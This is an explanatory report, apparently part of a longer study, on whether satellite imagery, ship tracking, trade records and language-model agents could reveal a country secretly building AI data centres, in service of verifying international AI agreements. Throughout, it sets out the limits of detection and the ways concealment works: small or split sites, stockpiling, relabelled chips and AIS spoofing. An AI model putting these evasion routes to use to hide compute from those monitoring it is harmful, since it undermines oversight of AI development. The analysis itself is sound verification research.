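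Epoch usually infers the type of chip in a data centre from what the owner has recently bought, allowing three months between sale and installation. This is reasonable for Google or Microsoft, but it would work badly for an AI leader that used its better AI to design more efficient chips and kept them off the market. Observers would assume the site used ordinary chips and underestimate its computing power.

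Independent evidence helps with both problems. Epoch has six estimates of the power used by each building at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and others from Epoch's own models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

### What images show at different resolutions

The Federation of American Scientists study of 2026 sets out what an analyst can recognise in ordinary satellite photographs. Together with Epoch's experience, it gives a rough guide:

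| Detail in the image | What an analyst can see |
|---|---|
| 10 metres per pixel (Sentinel-2, free) | Land clearing, the outline of the site, large buildings and their roofs |
| 50 centimetres | Main halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers with large fans |
| 30 centimetres or finer | The small fans on air-cooled chillers, which the cooling model needs |

Free images are often too coarse to measure a site, and a recent sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Buying such images is affordable for a few dozen suspicious sites but not for a whole country.

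The study then compares images with company announcements. Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, said in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. An image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, so the claim was accurate. Two fenced construction yards had appeared by May, five months before the announcement.

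Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the metal framework was still nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the initial phase would finish in December 2026.

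Ajman shows that an outsider can check a company's account of a known site without the company's help. Exaggerating progress is the opposite of hiding it, though, so the case doesn't show that images would expose a secret site.

At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, the study's author estimated power from the apparent size of a substation. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts. A third substation looked about the same size, so the author inferred another 150. The utility later confirmed that xAI expected that amount. Epoch's cooling model gave a much wider range for the site, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expectation of 300.

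The most consequential finding in Memphis came from aerial photographs, which by April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15 temporary ones. Residents complained, and the company began dismantling the extra turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines. The author thinks satellites could have revealed the extra turbines too, which seems likely because they are large and stood in the open.

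Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI's computing infrastructure, had argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power. According to the study, their main objection was that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The author concedes that satellites can't see chips indoors, but replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

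Both positions hold up reasonably well. Epoch's cooling model has since weakened the objection about power, but the objection about chip types still stands because Epoch's figures for chip types come mainly from sales data.

### Telling whether a site is running

A finished building may still be empty, but thermal images may help show whether chips are running inside. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues consider infrared especially promising for concealed data centres because chips produce so much heat. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for a building whose temperature barely changes over the day, because AI chips run and need cooling around the clock. They rate both ordinary and infrared satellite monitoring as feasible within a year.

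Neither work reports testing these proposals on data centres, but the equipment is improving. Satellite Vu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Images at that resolution should show useful heat signatures, according to the Federation of American Scientists study, which leaves checking this to future research. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a watcher would struggle to fly drones over a rival's territory.

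Ordinary images can also reveal activity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses seven high-resolution images and other records to follow the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from bare land to operation. The team concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because it was complete and some of its cooling fans showed coloured smears. Such smears appear when something moves between the moments a satellite records different colours, so the fans were probably turning. In March 2026, water vapour also seemed to be rising from its cooling towers. A second building had cooling towers by then but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. The team judged it operational in May, when its fans showed the same smears and cars were parked outside.

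Cooling can sometimes distinguish dense AI halls from ordinary ones, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. Epoch excludes one of the Huawei campus's three zones from its AI total because that zone lacks the cooling capacity that AI chips need. But an operator could still fill a building that has enough cooling for AI chips with less demanding equipment.

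### Small sites and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. Their explanation is that smaller sites use more ordinary cooling:

| Size of site | Typical cooling | What else has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100s, about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
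| 100 H100s, about 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit in one of these smaller buildings, where a cooling tower is unusual but not enough to identify a data centre. At that rate, a region with a million smaller buildings would have 30,000 with a cooling tower. An analyst would also have to consider the size of the towers, the generators and the power supply.

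The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, which missed all four smaller sites in the sample (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the classifier's false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many wrongly flagged buildings an analyst would have to check. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

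All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The Huawei site, at an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, falls within that range. They base this on judgement rather than experiment, and describe concealment as under-investigated. A leader could also divide the chips among a hundred smaller sites while staying within their ceiling of roughly a million untraced chips.

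Monitoring electricity use would catch some sites that look ordinary from above. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 such cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The watcher would also need records from the leader's utilities, and the leader could generate its own power.

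*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that protecting whistleblowers and tracking chips from factory to owner could still work if a developer spread its AI work over fairly small clusters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for using satellites, because the agency routinely uses satellite images to check states' accounts of their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The comparison is a little too favourable to satellites, because an open-source watcher has no such accounts to check and cannot send inspectors.

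### Why 15% is not a detection rate

Koopmanschap and Barten report that, as of November 2025, Epoch had located facilities with 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. This should not be read as a recall of 15%, because the project had just started and covered only 13 of the largest sites in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. The estimate for 6 November was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

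The share tripled within a year mainly because the researchers studied more sites, not because sites became easier to detect. They prioritised large sites and generally left out those that opened before 2024. A data centre may be missing from the list because nobody at Epoch has had time to investigate it. To calculate recall, someone would need a list of real sites that the researchers had tried to find, including the ones they missed.

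The figure could mislead in either direction. It understates what a determined search for large data centres could achieve, because Epoch deliberately looked at only some of them. It is even weaker evidence about hidden sites, because announcements and news reports had already revealed most of the sites on the list. Even 100% coverage of publicised data centres wouldn't show that the same methods could find a secret one.

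Epoch's count of chips traced to their owners is a separate measure, because sales records can show that a company bought a million chips without showing where it put them.

### The United States and China

Most of the sites Epoch covers are American. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an independent display of Epoch's data, counted three in China when the database had 86 sites. It attributes this to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building.

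China has many more buildings to consider. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that it had 633 hyperscale and large data centres in 2023, though probably only some of them run AI chips. Epoch AI has tried to correct the imbalance by including smaller sites abroad than in the US. Alibaba's Zhangbei, one of the Chinese sites it tracks, has about 66,000 H100-equivalents in its data, less than a twentieth of Colossus 2's capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch couldn't trace to a company.

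American sites are easier to study largely because local governments publish permits and companies publicise their projects. Even at Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch relied partly on disclosures. Builders started clearing the land after an official ceremony, and the local government later published the date of a completion filing. Epoch took the number of chips expected in one future building from a public report and adjusted it using the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%.

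A Chinese analyst studying the United States would therefore have far richer open data than an American analyst studying China. But this advantage would shrink if the American buildout were secret, because a covert project would presumably avoid the public permits and announcements that make ordinary sites easy to trace.

### How long the watcher has

Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. Epoch finds that the largest ones can go from empty land to operation in under two years. At Horinger, the first building was working 20 months after clearing began, and the site reached 170 megawatts 14 months after that.

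The early stages of construction can go quickly. The company SynMax used satellites to check 138 data-centre projects every week. It found that the fastest, one of Meta's, went from land clearing to its first structures in eight weeks. Someone who checked only every six months could miss the whole period when the ground was bare.

Finding a site later in construction leaves less time to respond. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling and power equipment is still missing. Spotting the site when builders clear the land may leave a year and a half before any chips run, while waiting for a roof leaves about five months. Low-resolution images are available roughly every three days in good weather, so delays usually happen because no one has noticed the site yet, not because images are lacking.

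Analysts can generally spot a site before they can measure it, because builders install the cooling equipment late. At Horinger's Building 4, several cooling towers were still missing in February 2025. Epoch reported them in place in March 2026 and judged the building operational two months later. Images of the foundations may allow a rough estimate a year sooner, since the Federation of American Scientists study suggests that they can show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

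Secrecy is also less useful if construction is slow. The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a secret site that matched today's largest but took 20 months to build would open with only about a seventh of the capacity of the largest site at that time. A leader that wanted a decisive advantage in compute would therefore have to hide one site much larger than any that exists today, or many smaller ones.

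### What software does and what people still do

Epoch uses AI mostly to search text. Language models help its researchers find company documents and permit databases and turn a vague location into a precise address, although the researchers sometimes still have to search by hand. Software also estimates a data centre's power and number of chips from measurements of its cooling equipment. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* describes free tools for downloading and processing satellite images, which shows that small groups can automate that step too.

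People still do most of the work with the images. When written sources give only a data centre's city or county, Epoch AI's researchers search images of the area by eye. They compare unfamiliar buildings with known ones and decide what kind of cooling each uses. They measure a campus by tracing its outline by hand. They also decide which estimate to trust when several disagree, as at Abilene.

The Federation of American Scientists study calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present", because it would need many training images and data centres are hard to tell from other industrial buildings. Clymer's classifier suggests this assessment is somewhat too pessimistic for large, unhidden sites, although its test was small. Software that counts fans on a roof would also be useful, and a person could easily check its results.

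A small team can do this work by hand for 99 data centres. A search of the hypothetical country might find 150,000 construction sites, and without news reports to show which ones matter, people or software would have to make the same judgements about all of them.

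## Following ships and goods

The watcher may be able to use the leader's imports to narrow down the construction sites it finds, since goods that cross a border usually leave a record. Ship tracks show which vessels reached which ports, and trade records show what the vessels carried and who bought the cargo.

AI chips add very little to freight traffic. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. A hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 57,000 of these chips, so its servers would weigh roughly 930 tonnes and fill about ten flights by a large cargo plane. All 20 sites would need fewer than 200 flights. Ship tracking is more useful for the bulky parts of a buildout, such as large transformers, gas turbines, steel and fuel.

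### How ships report their positions

International rules require AIS transmitters on all passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons (a measure of internal volume). A ship under way broadcasts every two to ten seconds on two radio channels. Each report contains the ship's identity number (MMSI), its speed and course, and its position from the onboard GPS receiver. Receivers on shore pick up ships within about 60 miles, and satellites cover the rest of the ocean less reliably. Companies such as Spire and Orbcomm sell the combined data.

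AIS exists to prevent collisions, so its designers assumed that ships would want to be seen. But a crew can switch the transmitter off, and the messages carry no proof of who sent them. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with a suitable radio can transmit under any ship's identity number.

### Matching radar images to broadcasts

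A watcher can look for ships missing from AIS by comparing it with satellite radar images, which show metal ships whether or not they are broadcasting. The largest published comparison, *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), used 753,030 Sentinel-1 images and 53 billion AIS positions. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean between 2017 and 2021, including the coastal waters where over three quarters of industrial activity takes place.

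Their method has five steps:

1. Software finds spots that are much brighter than the sea around them. The threshold changes with the local background, because rough water also reflects more.
2. A neural network checks whether each spot is a real object and estimates its length. It was right 97.5% of the time in testing, with a typical length error of about 22 metres.
3. For each broadcasting ship, the software works out where it probably was when the satellite took the image. It uses 1,296 probability maps, based on a year of real traffic, for different ship types, speeds and time gaps.
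4. It scores every plausible pairing of a broadcasting ship with a bright spot.
5. It accepts the best pairing, removes both from the list and repeats. The spots that remain are ships without a known broadcast.

The score is a product of three numbers:

score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here *p* is the probability that the ship was at that position, *L_detect* is the chance that the radar would have detected it, and *L_match* measures how well its registered length fits the length in the image. Suppose the radar shows a ship about 200 metres long, and both a 30-metre trawler and a 190-metre freighter were broadcasting nearby. The software would normally choose the freighter, even if the trawler was closer, because the trawler's length is a very poor match.

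If the cut-off for accepting a pairing is too strict, broadcasting ships appear to be silent, and if it is too loose, silent ships are mistaken for nearby broadcasting ones. Paolo and colleagues calculated that 17 million broadcasting ships should have appeared in the images, then chose the cut-off that produced that many matches.

The system detected more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. At most about 2% of its detections were false. It is therefore good at finding cargo ships, nearly all of which are longer than 50 metres. But it ignores everything within a kilometre of the shore, removes vessels that stay anchored for a long time and does worse when ships are close together. These limits make it weakest in ports, where a watcher would most want to see which ship is unloading.

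### How unusual a silent ship is

Paolo and colleagues found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as were 21–30% of transport and energy vessels, which matter more here. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of the untracked ships were fishing vessels.

Based on the images, about 30,000 vessels were untracked at any moment, and 23–37% of them were not fishing. That leaves roughly 7,000 to 11,000 untracked transport and energy vessels worldwide, far too many to treat each as a suspect. Many may have been broadcasting normally, since most were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, and governments can restrict the data from receivers on shore.

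Deliberately switching off a ship's tracking signal seems to be less common. UC Santa Cruz (2022) describes a study that separated intentional switch-offs from gaps in satellite coverage and found that the switch-offs hid up to 6% of commercial fishing vessels' activity. Some crews had legitimate reasons for switching off.

It is more useful to ask whether a particular ship should have been broadcasting. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) presents a system that estimates a ship's type and tonnage from a radar image before looking for an AIS match. A large freighter with no match would then stand out much more than a small boat with none.

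The meaning of a ship's silence also depends on the circumstances. On 21 April 2026, during the war with Iran, the maritime-data company Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which only 74 were transmitting, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026). When three in four ships are silent, a ship's silence is very weak evidence that it is carrying something secret.

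Radar can sometimes provide useful evidence that no ships are present. If it detects 80% of ships of a certain size that broadcast their positions, then 80 silent ships of that size in the images imply that about 100 were present. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combines radar and broadcast data in this way to estimate how many vessels were missed by both. It found almost no activity in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati, which suggests that no large hidden fleet was operating there. This inference is stronger than the one from the empty search of a country in the hypothetical case, because silent ships look much like the broadcasting ships used to measure how many radar detects.

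### Newer detectors

The latest gains are mainly in finding small boats. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps activity at sea, has added optical images with ten-metre pixels to its radar images, which have a resolution of about 20 metres. Its *Message from the CEO* reports that this nearly tripled the number of vessels it can detect. *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* explains that the optical images also show ships' wakes, so software can estimate a vessel's speed and direction from a single image.

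These systems already run routinely. A later version of *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) reports that Skylight, a free monitoring service, made 54,713 detections from Sentinel-1 radar in one week of April 2025. Results typically arrived five hours after the satellite took the image, but the satellite returned to the same place only every 14 days. Skylight's *Satellite Radar* now lists two working Sentinel-1 satellites, so the gaps between passes should be shorter.

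The gaps between images are still long compared with a voyage. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres a day, so it could cross an ocean between two images of the same area. Without AIS, the watcher has to guess which sightings belong to the same ship. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes a test of software that matches vessels between images aboard the satellite CogniSAT-6. This could help track ships that never broadcast, but only if the satellite photographs them often enough.

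Another problem is that a detector trained on AIS may learn to ignore silent ships, including some that the watcher most wants to find. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) labels a ship in a radar image only if it broadcast within 20 minutes of the picture, so silent ships count as empty sea in the training data. *xView3-SAR* (2022) reduces this problem by having human analysts check 991 radar images for ships that the AIS matching missed.

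Radar can also show what ships are doing when they aren't broadcasting their positions. Ollie Ballinger, a geographer at University College London, trained neural networks to find large ships lying side by side in radar images, which can mean they are transferring cargo. He compares the number of ships in the image with the number broadcasting. According to Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors*, he often finds more ships than signals when the cargo is illicit, such as sanctioned Russian oil.

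### Invented warships

Ship-tracking data can contain false positions as well as gaps left by ships that stop transmitting. The best-documented case of false positions began in February 2021, when AIS showed nine Swedish navy vessels apparently on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The navy told a Swedish newspaper that the positions were false.

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the analyst Bjorn Bergman investigated the tracks, which looked entirely plausible on a map. He examined the less visible parts of the AIS messages, which contain much more than position and speed, and found a pattern that appeared only in the false reports. A search of the global database then found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

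Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels with satellite images taken at the same time. None was where its false track placed it. When the same vessels were broadcasting normally, every available image showed a ship in the right place, which shows that the satellites could detect these ships when they were there.

One false track placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships about 20 miles off Ireland. A satellite image showed empty sea there, and photographs showed the ships in port elsewhere. Another false track put the American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen in the Baltic four days before it arrived in Virginia, but the ship could not have sailed that far in four days.

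Other tracks were more dangerous. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa. A few days later, HMS Defender did sail through disputed waters around Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Euronews (2021) that an unknown actor had created the false track.

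Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks or how they entered the data. The data listed a shore receiver, not a satellite, as the source of every suspect position. For one position near Kiel, the listed receiver was in Poland, more than 300 miles away and well beyond normal range. This suggests someone may have added the reports to the data stream without broadcasting them at sea.

The case is encouraging for watchers because one analyst exposed a careful forgery using commercial AIS data and free satellite images. But his search depended on a mistake that appeared in all the false tracks he found. It could not find forgeries without that mistake, so nobody knows what fraction of the false tracks it caught.

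### False positions from real ships

Most false tracks since then have come from real ships. A transmitter on land or in the air can broadcast fake GPS signals that overpower the real ones, a practice called *GPS spoofing*. The ship's receiver calculates the wrong position, and AIS broadcasts it. In April 2024, more than 100 cargo vessels appeared to jump to Beirut airport, according to Lloyd's List.

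Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for such interference in position reports from more than 367,000 vessels over about ten weeks in late 2024 and early 2025. Their software predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flags a report that is more than five kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or puts the ship on land. It counts an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports within half an hour are flagged. The software then looks for places where several ships had episodes at once.

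It found 31 such zones. Thirteen matched outside evidence of spoofing, and nine more had distinctive patterns, such as ships apparently sailing in perfect circles. The other nine were less clear. In the Red Sea, the false tracks followed the same latitude, to five decimal places, as those that preceded the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia five months later.

The spread of this interference makes AIS harder to use even when nobody is trying to hide a shipment. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March 2026, vessels near the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* describes signals from apparently fictitious ships with names such as Jersey Devil 404. Anyone counting ships through the strait from AIS alone could miscount them for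 several unrelated reasons.

A ship can also falsify its own position. Raymaker and colleagues describe the Hyperion, a tanker sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, whose signal placed it inland near Vladivostok during voyages to China. Nearby ships' signals showed no such error, so the crew had probably falsified the tanker's. Insurers and ports treat long silences as a warning sign, so sanctioned ships have a reason to send false positions rather than go silent. Raymaker and colleagues identified 16 to 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably doing this, depending on how strict the test was.

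Other ships use a false identity. Fortune describes tankers near Hormuz that broadcast the identity numbers of ships scrapped years earlier. Analysts can sometimes catch them by comparing AIS data with lists of scrapped vessels, or by checking whether the ship in a satellite image matches the length recorded for its identity number.

### How well software catches false reports

Simple rules catch crude errors in ship-tracking data. *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* flags any track that includes a speed above 50 knots or a position on land, and gives the example of a ship that reported 3.2 knots while its positions implied 92. The fake warship tracks of 2021 mostly showed believable speeds and locations, so a rule like this would have missed many of them.

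| False report | What may expose it | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| GPS interference across a region | Many ships make impossible movements together | Strong evidence in 22 of 31 zones (Raymaker and colleagues) |
| One ship reports a false position | Impossible movement, or a satellite image of the ship elsewhere | Individual cases, with no measured recall |
| One ship uses another's identity | Differences between their radio transmitters | 88.8% of unknown transmitters detected, with 5.3% false alarms (Abdul Razak and colleagues) |
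| A track with no ship behind it | Errors in the messages, or an empty satellite image | All 15 vessels checked had false tracks (Global Fishing Watch) |

Raymaker and colleagues had no list of real spoofing incidents to test against, so the share of incidents their software catches is unknown. Its false-alarm rate seems low, since it typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. But by design it misses displacements under five kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference that affects only one ship. It would therefore miss a leader that interfered with a single ship's signal to disguise one delivery.

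Abdul Razak and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't depend on the message's content. Every transmitter has small flaws in its electronics that slightly distort its signal. Their system learns these flaws from known ships, then compares them with 50 later transmissions, or about two to eight minutes of traffic. They recorded ships at the Bosphorus over 13 days and tested the system on signals sent at least ten days after it had learned the flaws.

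The system was also very good at recognising when one known ship claimed to be another, ranking the impostor as more suspicious than an honest ship about 99% of the time. But it needs earlier recordings of the ship, and all its data came from one receiver. If 150 known, honest ships passed in a day, its false-alarm rate of 5.3% would mean about eight false alarms. The test didn't include anyone who could imitate another transmitter's flaws.

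Images from independent satellites remain the most direct check, because faking a ship's track doesn't make the ship appear in them. But they only help if a satellite photographed the place at the right moment. In many of the suspected cases from 2021, none had, so Bergman couldn't confirm whether a ship had been there.

### What trade records contain

Knowing that a ship arrived does not reveal what it carried. For that the watcher needs paperwork, and each kind contains something different:

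- A *customs declaration* gives the importer, exporter, country of origin, weight and value of the goods. It also classifies them with a product code whose first six digits are the same in most countries.
- A *bill of lading* is the carrier's receipt for the cargo. It normally names the sender, the recipient, the ports and the ship, and briefly describes the goods.
- A *company register* lists a firm's address, directors and date of formation, and sometimes its owners.

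Access to cargo records is uneven. In the United States, data companies sell bills of lading for most imports that arrive by sea, although an importer can ask customs to withhold its name. Air cargo records are not public, which is a serious gap because chips normally travel by plane. A rival government can also close its own records.

If country A won't publish its imports, the watcher may still find them in country B's public records of exports to A. When both countries publish figures, comparing them can also reveal goods that left B but never officially arrived in A. Most such differences have innocent explanations, since countries record freight costs and re-exported goods differently.

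### How models read the records

The first task is to recognise the same company under different names. A Chinese firm may appear in Chinese characters in one record, in a phonetic spelling in another and under an English trading name in a third. Checking a million company names against each other would take about 500 billion comparisons, so software first groups records that share something, such as a rare word or a phone number. A model then compares the names, addresses and directors within each group and scores how likely each pair is to be the same company.

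The watcher can search the network of linked records for *front companies*, which trade on behalf of a hidden buyer. A new company with no website that imports expensive servers is suspicious, especially if it shares a director with a sanctioned firm. But a model that treats a shared address as strong evidence would connect companies that have never dealt with each other, because thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same formation agent's address.

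Models also flag shipments that don't make sense. A server with eight H100 chips costs around $300,000, or roughly $2,300 a kilogram, so a shipment of "computer parts" at that price is worth checking. A shipment routed through a country where the named buyer has no use for the goods is also worth checking. These tests work only if at least part of the paperwork is true.

In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) tested how well a model can find false customs declarations. They worked with Nigeria's customs service and the World Customs Organization, using five years of import data. Their system first uses decision trees to find combinations of features that often accompany fraud, such as a certain product at a certain price. A neural network then weighs these combinations, taking the importer and product code into account. It predicts both whether a declaration is fraudulent and how much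 extra tax an inspection would recover.

About 2.24% of the declarations in the test were fraudulent. When officers inspected the 1% that the model ranked highest, 92.7% of those were fraudulent, and the inspections recovered 49.3% of the missing revenue. In a batch of 100,000 declarations, officers would inspect 1,000 and find 927 of the 2,240 frauds, compared with about 22 if they chose 1,000 at random.

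This result is impressive, but detecting customs fraud is easier than finding a covert buildout. Customs fraud is common enough to provide thousands of examples, and most of it has the same simple motive of paying less tax. If only one declaration in 100,000 belonged to a hidden buildout, a model with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise about 75 false alarms per 100,000 declarations, and only about one flag in 180 would be real. Its recall would probably be lower too, because nobody could supply enough examples of hidden buildouts to train it.

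### A chip-smuggling case

In August 2025 the US Department of Justice charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, with illegally exporting advanced AI chips to China. The announcement contains allegations that prosecutors would still have to prove, but it shows where each piece of evidence came from.

According to prosecutors, the company was formed shortly after the United States began requiring licences for such exports in 2022. Export records showed at least 21 shipments to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Firms in Hong Kong and China, rather than the recipients, paid for the goods, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Agents then searched the office and seized phones, on which they reported finding messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

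| Evidence | Who could see it | What software could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The company was new | Anyone who checked the company register | Flag new firms that trade in controlled goods |
| The recipients were freight companies | The US government, because individual export filings are confidential | Flag recipients that were unlikely to use the chips themselves |
| Somebody else paid | Banks and investigators | Match payments to shipments |
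| Messages about the real destination | Agents with a search warrant | Translate and search the messages |

Prosecutors didn't say that machine learning played any part. Software could plausibly have flagged the first three pieces of evidence, but only the first was available to someone without government powers. Agents obtained the messages, which explained the purpose of the route, by seizing the phones.

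A second case shows the value of a leak even more directly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the minister K. Shanmugam said he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. He said the investigation had started with an anonymous tip. Singapore's trade is among the best documented in the world, and its government could examine the paperwork itself, but it still needed someone to point out the shipments.

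False descriptions can defeat a search of the records. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a separate scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently invented brand, and the shipping papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts. A model that reads only the papers is unlikely to detect this if the declared price and weight are also believable. Someone would have to inspect the shipment or trace the chips from the original sale.

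### A leader that buys little from abroad

Smugglers leave these traces because they need something another country makes. A leader that produced its own chips, machines and materials could move them from factory to data centre without a customs declaration. Ships sailing between its own ports would still show up on AIS and radar, but the watcher would rarely know what they carried. Domestic lorries and trains would leave no public record.

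No country is known to have reached this point for the most advanced chips. Making them still requires ASML's machines (which contain German optics), chemicals that come largely from Japan, and high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. A leader might replace one of these suppliers and still depend on the others. Even if it owned the machines, it would need spare parts and people who could repair them.

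The imports a leader still depended on would vary by country. The United States imports most of its large power transformers, which are heavy, slow to make and hard to ship discreetly. China makes its own transformers but has had more difficulty replacing foreign chip-making equipment. A watcher would do better to list the few goods a particular leader needs from abroad and track those closely than to search all of its trade for anything odd.

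The watcher could also look for goods that stop arriving. If a leader that normally exports chips started keeping more of them, its customers' import records would show a drop. An ordinary shortage or a new export rule would produce the same drop, so the drop would only be a reason to look further.

Stockpiling weakens all these clues. Chip-making machines last many years, and a leader can buy extra parts before it starts anything secret. The purchases would then appear in old records, made when they looked like normal business.

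## Reading online traces with language models

A leader that makes its own chips can stay out of trade records, but it still needs people to design, build, guard and run its sites. Those people and their employers leave traces online. A single trace can contain a plain statement of what a building is for, which satellite images usually lack.

The relevant sentence may be in a Chinese-language provincial tender or a canteen review, so finding it requires reading a great deal of text. A *language-model agent* is a language model that can use tools such as a search engine. In the usual design, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the agent alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and each result informs the next step.

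| Trace | What it may reveal | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Skills, location and timing of a project | Comparison across thousands of employers |
| Tenders and contract awards | What an organisation buys, and from whom | Translation and sorting |
| Research papers | Who works on what, and who pays | Tracking of authors across languages |
| Code and datasets | What somebody is training a model to do | A wide search of sites where people share such files |
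| Photographs | Equipment, interiors, surroundings | A guess at the location |
| Fitness-app routes | Where staff live and exercise | Linking of one person's routes and accounts |
| Map labels and reviews | The purpose of individual buildings | Sorting of reviews by building |

Researchers can also leave a trace when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they might be working on a bomb. An agent could look for AI researchers in a country who have stopped publishing, though many will have done so just because they joined a company that keeps its research private.

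### Military shopping lists

Armies have to tell companies what they want to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help pick out the relevant requests and to translate every one into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.

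The requests reveal a good deal about the PLA's priorities, which included using AI to detect American ships and submarines, counter American space systems, and generate and detect deepfakes. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished weapons. Individual notices can be quite specific. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites one for a system that would use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

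*Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, analysed 343 AI contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. The two collections differ in period and type of document, so the increase from 343 to 9,000 isn't due only to language models. Still, few research groups could pay people to translate 9,000 notices.

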